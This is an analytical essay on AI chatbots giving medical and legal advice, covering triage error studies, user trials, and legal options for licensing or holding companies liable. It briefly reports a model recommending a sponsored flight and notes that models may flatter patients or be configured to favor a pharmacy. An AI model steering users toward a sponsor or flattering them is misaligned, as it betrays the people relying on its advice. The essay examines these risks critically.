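The new danger is that one mistake reaches everyone in the same situation. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. In 33 of 64 answers to the clear emergencies, the feature advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

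That failure rate of 52% comes from 64 answers about only two illnesses, and a severe asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The feature got the asthma patient wrong in 28 of 32 attempts, but it made no such error in 128 further answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis. Some emergency doctors might misjudge the asthma patient too, but others would catch the problem, whereas the feature would send home almost every patient who described the same attack.

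Small changes in wording can also disable a safeguard for everyone. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when a patient mentioned thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the same description included normal laboratory results.

Other tests are more encouraging. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that newer chatbots caught most psychiatric emergencies and tended to recommend more urgent care than patients needed. A model wrote the test messages, which may have made them clearer than a distressed person's would be.

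Utah's sandbox recorded one harm-related complaint for every 8,468 services. As a rough estimate, a million consultations a day would produce about 118 such complaints a day at that rate, or about 43,000 a year. A million is a modest assumption, since OpenAI reports that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week.

The rate may not carry over, for several reasons:

- It rests on nine complaints. Chance alone could put the daily figure anywhere between about 54 and 224.
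- Lawyers took part in the work of every Utah firm.
- A Utah service could be a document or a court filing, while many chatbot consultations are quick questions with little at stake.
- Utah's clients had an office to complain to, and chatbot users may not.

Judging the answers directly gives a much higher figure. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors reviewed 888 answers from four chatbots and rated 5% to 13% of them unsafe, depending on the chatbot. At 5%, a million answers would include 50,000 unsafe ones. Many users would ignore an unsafe answer or come to no harm from it, and companies have since replaced those models. The study also compared the chatbots only with one another, so it does not show whether doctors would have done better. Still, the gap between 118 and 50,000 suggests that a regulator would learn little about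 bad advice from counting complaints.

### Who answers for the mistake?

A model has no license for a board to revoke, but a court or regulator can fine the company and order it to withdraw a product. In one respect that is a stronger power than revoking a license, because a single correction to the asthma advice would reach every user of ChatGPT Health at once, while California removed 126 doctors from practice in a year, one at a time.

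The power is weaker in other respects. When a company is fined, its shareholders pay, and no individual needs to fear losing a career. The New York court thought that fear kept lawyers honest. A regulator would also hesitate to shut down a general chatbot over its legal answers when the same product helps people with homework and recipes. Athni notes that scholars dispute whether systems that owe patients no fiduciary duty should fill a doctor's role.

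Evidence of how a model behaved can also disappear. Wu's team tested four OpenAI models, but Maier's team, publishing a month later, could access only two of them. In Maier's tests, one of those two, GPT-4o, recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with about 71% in Wu's. Maier's team suspects that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. A medical board can question the doctor who gave the advice, but a court examining a chatbot's advice a year later may find a different model under the same name unless the company has kept the old one.

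### What people do with the advice

Most of these tests grade a model's reply to a written case, but real users do not arrive with one. In Bean, Payne and colleagues' *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study led from Oxford, 1,298 UK adults each played a patient in one or two of ten scenarios that doctors wrote. They had to name the likely conditions and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

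On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used the models, and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the user's first message left out important facts. Even when a model named the right condition, users often failed to pick it out from the wrong ones. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

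The study used models from 2024, and participants with an imaginary headache may try less hard than people with a real one. But better medical knowledge alone would probably not close the gap, since the models already named the right conditions 95% of the time. They needed to draw out the missing facts, as a good doctor does. The models also scored better when the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated ones, so a company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could be too confident in it.

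Chen's experiment involved real patients who went on to see a doctor, and its results were milder. Patients with access to the chatbot were no worse off in the short term, and slightly fewer came back within two weeks, though that difference was only marginally significant. They reported less satisfaction with the visit and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, but their doctors found them clearer about their symptoms. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, so the findings on satisfaction are weak.

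These experiments concerned medicine, but missing facts are probably at least as big a problem in law, because laypeople seldom know which facts matter. The injured man might describe his bills in detail and never mention that he has stopped working overtime. People are acting on such advice anyway. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people who represent themselves in US federal civil courts, though this does not mean that they win more often.

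### Better than nothing?

Supporters of AI advice object that all these comparisons use the wrong standard. Butler argues that most people with a legal problem are choosing between a chatbot and nothing, rather than between a chatbot and a lawyer. Nathanael Player of Utah's courts similarly described the sandbox's standard as whether a service is better than "the absolute nothing that people currently have available to them."

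Markovich (2025) says in *Scaling Justice* that 92% of low-income people get no legal help or too little. She would require regulators to show, with data, that a legal tool causes harm before they restrict it, and she thinks product liability and consumer law protect users in the meantime. She also quotes the lawyer Damien Riehl, who asks why regulators would pursue small legal companies while large companies' general chatbots answer the same questions.

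Riehl's point is hard to answer, because a rule that stops a tenants' app but leaves the general chatbot alone would push tenants toward the product with less legal expertise behind it. Markovich's argument about the burden of proof is less convincing. Utah ran a program partly to collect evidence of harm and learned little, and the best evidence is now in conversation logs that the companies control.

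The strength of the access argument depends on the problem. In Bean's study the alternative to a chatbot was a search engine, and people who used the search engine did no worse than those who used the chatbot. The injured man can also hire a lawyer, which a tenant facing eviction usually can't, because injury lawyers charge nothing up front and compete for clients. If a chatbot talks him out of calling one, he may end up worse off than if he had no chatbot. The argument is much stronger for the tenant, for someone sued over a small debt, and for a patient who cannot afford a doctor.

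Models also have an advantage over professionals because anyone can test them repeatedly. Ramaswamy's team gave ChatGPT Health the same asthma case 32 times and found a consistent mistake. A doctor would notice if the same patient came in 32 times. The team also changed only the patient's race or sex and found no significant effect on the advice, though the sample was too small to rule one out. Conversation logs let Chen's team see what the chatbot had told patients, while the records of the doctors' side of the visit contained only a diagnosis and a list of orders.

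Human professionals have conflicts of interest too, as the black lung readings and the private equity studies suggest. The Sichuan hospital, like most public hospitals in China, earns more when its doctors do more. Medicines made up about 70% of outpatient spending in such hospitals between 2014 and 2019. The chatbot reduced prescribing most among the doctors who had prescribed most heavily. Its caution about drugs may have partly offset their incentive to sell them, though Chen and colleagues do not claim that patients were better off overall. That benefit also depended on the appointment that followed, because a patient who asked only the chatbot would have had no doctor to examine him or prescribe a drug he needed.

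## How could a company lawfully offer a model's professional judgment?

A company that wants its model to advise the man with the broken leg, rather than just inform him, has several legal options. It can sell general information and disclaim anything more, pay a license holder to check each answer, or work for a practice that license holders own. It can also seek a license for itself or its model, where a state offers one. A state could instead require no license but hold the company to a professional's duties to its customers. These options differ most in who pays when the advice is bad and who can prevent more bad advice.

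| Legal form | Who holds the license | Who is liable | Who can stop the service | Old harms it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information with disclaimers | Nobody | The company, mainly for misleading claims | Consumer regulators, or a licensing board if answers become advice | Few. The company can still slant the information. |
| Professional review of each answer | The reviewer | The reviewer and usually the employer | The reviewer, one answer at a time, or the board that licenses the reviewer | Lay control and missing accountability, if the review is real |
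| Professional corporation managed by the AI company | The professionals who own and staff it | The professional corporation, its staff and sometimes the manager | Boards, attorneys general, and the owner if the contract allows it | Lay control and missing accountability, unless the company can replace the owner |
| License for the company | The company | The company and sometimes named individuals | The licensing authority | Missing accountability, and divided loyalty if the license terms forbid steering |
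| License or approval for the model | Usually the developer | The developer, hospital or supervising clinician | The licensing body, and any hospital that uses the model | Commercial exploitation of useless products |
| Duties without a license | Nobody | Whoever controls the system | Courts, usually after someone is hurt | Divided loyalty and missing accountability |

### General information and a disclaimer

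A company can publish information without a license. Adding a disclaimer to advice does not turn it into information, though under some laws, such as the Texas software exemption, a disclaimer is enough. Elsewhere, the model can give information but, like an Illinois court clerk, cannot tell a user whether to sign a document.

The main objection is that a conversation can turn into advice without anyone noticing. The Petrie-Flom Center observes that in ordinary practice, an appointment, a fee or a clinic helps to show that treatment has begun. Chatbots offer few such signs, because one subscription covers both homework help and conversations about a user's distress. The company can reply that it could measure the problem before release by asking the model thousands of "should I" questions and counting how often it recommends something. That might keep the company within the law, but the man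 would still not know whether to sign, and he could ask a less careful chatbot.

### A license holder who checks each answer

If a doctor reads the model's answer and can change it before the patient sees it, the advice is hers. Existing law generally allows this, as long as her employer may lawfully employ her. Her review is only a formality if she lacks the time or information to disagree.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 questions about medicines a day. Checking each answer for three minutes would take 5,000 hours, or 625 doctors working eight hours each. If the company hired 35 doctors, they would have about ten seconds per answer.

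Utah may soon write the difference into law. In November 2026 its AI office and a state legislator posted a draft bill for the 2027 session, which the office calls "not set in stone." Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an article on a health care blog, summarizes it. Under the draft, a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Five practices would not count as meaningful review:

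- checking a sample of the answers
- checking an answer after the patient has received it
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting an answer go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the clinician too many answers, too little time or too little information

Reviewing each answer for ten seconds would presumably fail the last test. Doctronic's later stages would also fail, because doctors would at first check renewals only after they were issued, and later check only a sample. The draft would allow such a system to run only under an agreement with the state, as Doctronic's does now. In November, a practitioner was still authorizing every Doctronic renewal, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026).

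The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says every prescription in its pilots is issued under a doctor's license, even when the software sends it straight to the pharmacy. In those cases the doctor has approved a protocol and may never have heard of the patient. The patient can name that doctor in a lawsuit, but Doctronic's agreement largely shields the doctor from discipline. The office's agenda, *Policy Work*, calls for a rule that places responsibility where someone made the real decision, "rather than on whoever is easiest to name." By that standard, the company should be responsible for a renewal that no doctor read.

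Even a reviewer with enough time has a reason to agree with the software. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic describes, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the story had no AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. Utah's draft adds a legal presumption that clinicians who act on a wrong answer met the standard of care, if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. A doctor worried about lawsuits would then find it safer to follow the model than to overrule it.

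Companies can reduce this pressure by having the reviewer form a judgment before seeing the model's. In a second study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The extra reading uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

### A practice that professionals own

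Telehealth companies often put their doctors in a professional corporation and manage it for a fee, and an AI company could do the same. The arrangement depends on keeping clinical judgment separate from business services, but an AI company would supply the model as well as the billing, so part of the judgment would come from the company managing the practice.

Suppose Dr. Lee's clinic offers the company's chatbot, whose instructions specify when to send a patient with bleeding gums to a doctor. Whoever writes that instruction makes a clinical decision. For her ownership to be more than nominal, Dr. Lee would have to be able to read and change the instructions, refuse a new version of the model, and switch suppliers without losing her shares. Law firms have a similar option, as long as they pay a flat fee for the software rather than a share of their legal fees.

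*Bringing Order to Cybermedicine* (Monnich, 2001), an early argument for applying the corporate practice ban to online medicine, cites two German researchers who posed as a transplant patient with painful blisters and wrote to 17 medical websites. Ten replied. Three of those declined to advise, five correctly identified shingles and urged prompt treatment, and two gave doubtful answers, one from a self-described naturopath and the other from a self-described nutritionist. These results are better evidence for checking who gives the advice than for checking who owns the website.

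The professional corporation is a formality, as its critics say, when its owner can be replaced. Its defenders can answer that Oregon and California have begun to fix this problem. But neither state's measures cover a model's instructions, so a state that relied on professional corporations would have to add control over those instructions to its list of clinical decisions.

### A license for the company

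England and Arizona already license companies to provide legal services, including Garfield.Law in England. For medicine, the nearest equivalent is a model bill, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses, posted it as a draft for debate. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale, promotes a similar bill. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

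ALEC's draft would license the company itself as a health care provider. It would waive the ban on corporate practice only as far as needed for the company to hold that license and bill for its AI services, so the ban would still protect human doctors from the company's control. Owners with 10% or more would have to pass background checks, and the company would have to carry malpractice insurance and name a medical director. The company would start with a provisional license, normally for two years, and earn a full one by performing at least as well as a reasonably careful human provider.

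The draft has large gaps. It requires no license for software that only advises patients about preventive care or about chronic and non-critical conditions, if the patient is expected to make the decision. A chatbot that suggested skipping a blood thinner might therefore not need a license or have to meet any of the duties attached to one. If the state misses its deadline, usually 90 days, the company gets a temporary license based on its own sworn statement. During the trial period, when the state knows least about the system, the draft would also cap damages for pain and suffering for companies that substantially comply.

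Arizona's experience suggests more broadly that a license can reassure customers more than a small regulator's supervision justifies. But a licensing authority can demand records and act before anyone sues, which a court generally cannot. England's named solicitors also risk their careers. ALEC's medical director would carry less personal risk, because under the draft the role does not by itself create liability for the system's answers.

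### A license for the model

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, but a language model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and answer questions about both. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) therefore proposes licensing such models much as states license clinicians.

Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes how licensing a model could parallel licensing a doctor. The model would pass technical tests and then work under supervision in accredited health systems, as a medical resident does. Its license would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Hospitals could restrict the model further or switch it off. The regulator would rerun the tests every year and could order changes or revoke the license.

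Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal to license AI models in *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The model would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the national medical licensing exam, and then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed the cases. Its license might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe, and would expire after a year or two. Congress would create a federal office to run the system. Tanner reports that 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care by the end of July 2026. Without a federal standard, a developer faces many different rules.

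The two groups disagree about exams. Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that a board-style exam is "no longer a meaningful benchmark," because a model can excel at test questions and still invent facts or flatter the patient. The Oxford-led study supports him, since the models it tested did much better alone than when real people used them. Supervised practice with real patients is a better test, but it takes longer, and a developer may replace the model before the trial ends.

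*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial that *JAMA Internal Medicine* published with the first proposal, warns that regulators would have to define who is responsible and find enough expertise. Bressman's group would hold developers liable when a model acts more independently on lower-risk tasks, and the supervising clinician and hospital liable for higher-risk tasks. The developer could thus escape liability for the most dangerous errors, though only it can retrain the model.

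A model's license is also weak evidence of its loyalty, because a model could pass every test and then run in an app that instructs it to favor one pharmacy. Bergman proposes licensing the model for a defined use in a particular setting, which would let a regulator examine the app's instructions too.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a licensing-style review of its own, in which benchmark tests would come before confirmation in clinical use. But its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes no change in policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to conduct such a review. None of these proposals covers legal advice, and no American agency approves legal software before it goes on sale.

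### Duties without a license

A state could instead let companies give advice freely and hold them to a professional's duties. Courts once did something similar to hospitals.

In November 1960, 18-year-old Dorrence Darling broke his leg in a college football game. The doctor on emergency duty at Charleston Community Memorial Hospital in Illinois put the leg in a plaster cast. Darling's toes swelled, darkened and went cold, and a stench filled the room. After two weeks he moved to a hospital in St. Louis, where surgeons eventually amputated the leg below the knee. The doctor settled for $40,000, and Darling's suit against the hospital went to a jury.

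In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the hospital relied on the corporate practice ban, arguing that only a licensed individual may practice medicine and that a hospital therefore has no power to command or forbid anything a doctor does. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a $110,000 judgment against it. The court held that the jury could reasonably find that the nurses had not checked the circulation in the patient's leg often enough, and that the hospital should have reviewed the doctor's work or brought in a specialist. It also let the jury consider state licensing rules, accreditation standards and the hospital's own bylaws as evidence of what a careful hospital would do.

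Before *Darling*, no court had held a hospital directly liable in this way, according to *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital and Its Legacy* (Wiet, 2005). Wiet, a former hospital lawyer, uses the term "hotel defense" for the older argument that a hospital merely provides rooms and finds professionals who act on their own responsibility. Illinois later extended the duty to an HMO in a case about how many patients one doctor could reasonably have, so patients could sue the institution over caseloads, which had long been a subject of complaint.

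An AI company that says it only supplies a tool makes a version of the hotel defense. A court that followed *Darling* could ask whether the company monitored its model's answers, acted on warnings and passed dangerous cases to a human. The company's published safety policies might serve as evidence, as the hospital's bylaws did. The comparison is much weaker for a general chatbot than for a paid medication app, because Darling was a hospital patient and the state had already written rules for hospitals.

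Utah's November draft would explicitly allow whoever controls a system to be sued for malpractice as a health care provider if the system acts before a clinician reviews its answer. That includes the developer and anyone with the practical ability to configure or disable the system, and the patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Utah would still require an agreement with the state before such a system could run.

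In *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, Markovich (2026) proposes limiting unauthorized practice rules to people who represent others in court and regulating other legal services, including software, through the law of fraud, negligence and false advertising. The weakness of her proposal is that negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses. A statute that gave legal AI companies a fiduciary duty could let a tenant who gave up her home on bad advice sue for those losses.

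ALEC's draft shows what such a duty might require. A company licensed to let its AI carry out treatment could not configure it to favor the company's finances when a similar option is better value for the patient. Any licensed company would have to keep advertising out of the clinical encounter and store each version of its system, including the instructions, for two years. Regulators could compare how often the system recommended the company's own affiliates with the regional average.

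Two exceptions weaken these rules. The company can meet its duty regarding a recommended affiliate by disclosing the connection, although the e-book experiment gave reason to doubt that such labels work. The storage rule also exempts parts of the system that the company cannot access, such as another developer's language model, so an app built on such a model might be unable to reproduce the advice it gave.

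Liability usually comes too late for the person hurt, and few people sue over a small loss. Defenders of liability can reply that a company repeats the same mistake for thousands of customers, so their combined claims would give it a strong reason to correct the model. Liability would work this way only if customers can combine their claims, so a law that relied on it would have to forbid waivers like LegalZoom's.

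### Would licenses protect patients or incumbents?

The bar's campaign against the auto clubs and the AMA's fight with Group Health give people good reason to be suspicious of any license. Under ALEC's draft, oversight is meant to protect public health "rather than the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions." In the DoNotPay case, Commissioner Ferguson referred to "lawyers' monopoly on legal service."

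Established professionals also have knowledge that regulators need. Utah's medical board had an interest in keeping prescription renewals in doctors' hands, but the state later removed flecainide, a heart drug that its own reviewers had approved, from the list of drugs Doctronic could renew. A sensible arrangement would let professionals give evidence but not decide who may compete with them.

ALEC's draft uses a nine-member advisory board to guard against professional self-interest. A new rule that materially restricted AI providers would need six votes. The four clinicians and one public member hold only five, so at least one of the four members chosen for expertise in fields such as AI, ethics or patient safety would have to agree. If a governor filled those four seats from the AI industry, the companies could block any such rule.

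Licenses could also protect the largest AI companies from smaller rivals. A large company can easily afford a supervised trial, malpractice insurance and the bond of at least $50,000 that ALEC's draft requires, but a nonprofit that wants to help tenants may not be able to. This is a reason to require licenses only for services that can do serious harm, such as changing a prescription, and to let information services operate under consumer law.

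### One company, two services, four places

Suppose a company has two apps. One tells tenants facing eviction whether to pay, move out or fight the case. The other tells patients whether to keep taking a medicine, such as the blood thinner that may be making the injured man's gums bleed. The company wants the model to answer both kinds of question on its own.

| Place | Tenancy advice | Medication advice | Unsettled |
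|---|---|---|---|
| California | Lawyers advise through a firm they own, and the company supplies software for a flat fee. | Doctors advise through a professional corporation that the company manages. | Whether a chatbot that claims no expertise practices law. Whether the company may keep a right to replace the doctor who owns the practice. |
| Utah | The court's sandbox, if it admits the company before closing in 2027 | An agreement with the state for renewals. A doctor must decide on any change of dose. | Whether the court will exempt AI that carries a notice. Whether the legislature will pass the November draft. |
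| Arizona | A licensed company with outside owners, in which a lawyer advises | A licensed clinician advises. | How closely a lawyer must check the model's answers. How far a business corporation may employ the clinicians. |
| England | No license for advice alone. The company needs one to conduct the court case. | The law does not reserve advice to doctors, but it restricts prescribing and regulates software meant to guide treatment as a medical device. | Whether a service with no clinician must also register as a health care provider. |

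England is the easiest place to offer the tenancy app, at least until the landlord sues. Utah could become almost as easy if its Supreme Court, which regulates legal practice, adopted the August proposal. The state AI office's sandbox is open to every regulated field, but the court would presumably have to consent to including a legal app.

Of the three states, only Utah would let the medication app's model renew the man's prescription, and even there a doctor would have to decide what to do about his bleeding gums. In England, the company might be able to advise him without a doctor, but only after meeting the rules for medical devices.

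A practice could probably offer a model's professional judgment lawfully in all four places if lawyers or doctors owned it, held whatever local license it needed, and checked every answer before the customer saw it. This is the most expensive design. At the $250 an hour that Utah's cost study assumed for a lawyer, three minutes of review would add $12.50 to each answer. A tenant might pay that once to learn whether to fight her eviction, but probably not for each of twenty follow-up questions.
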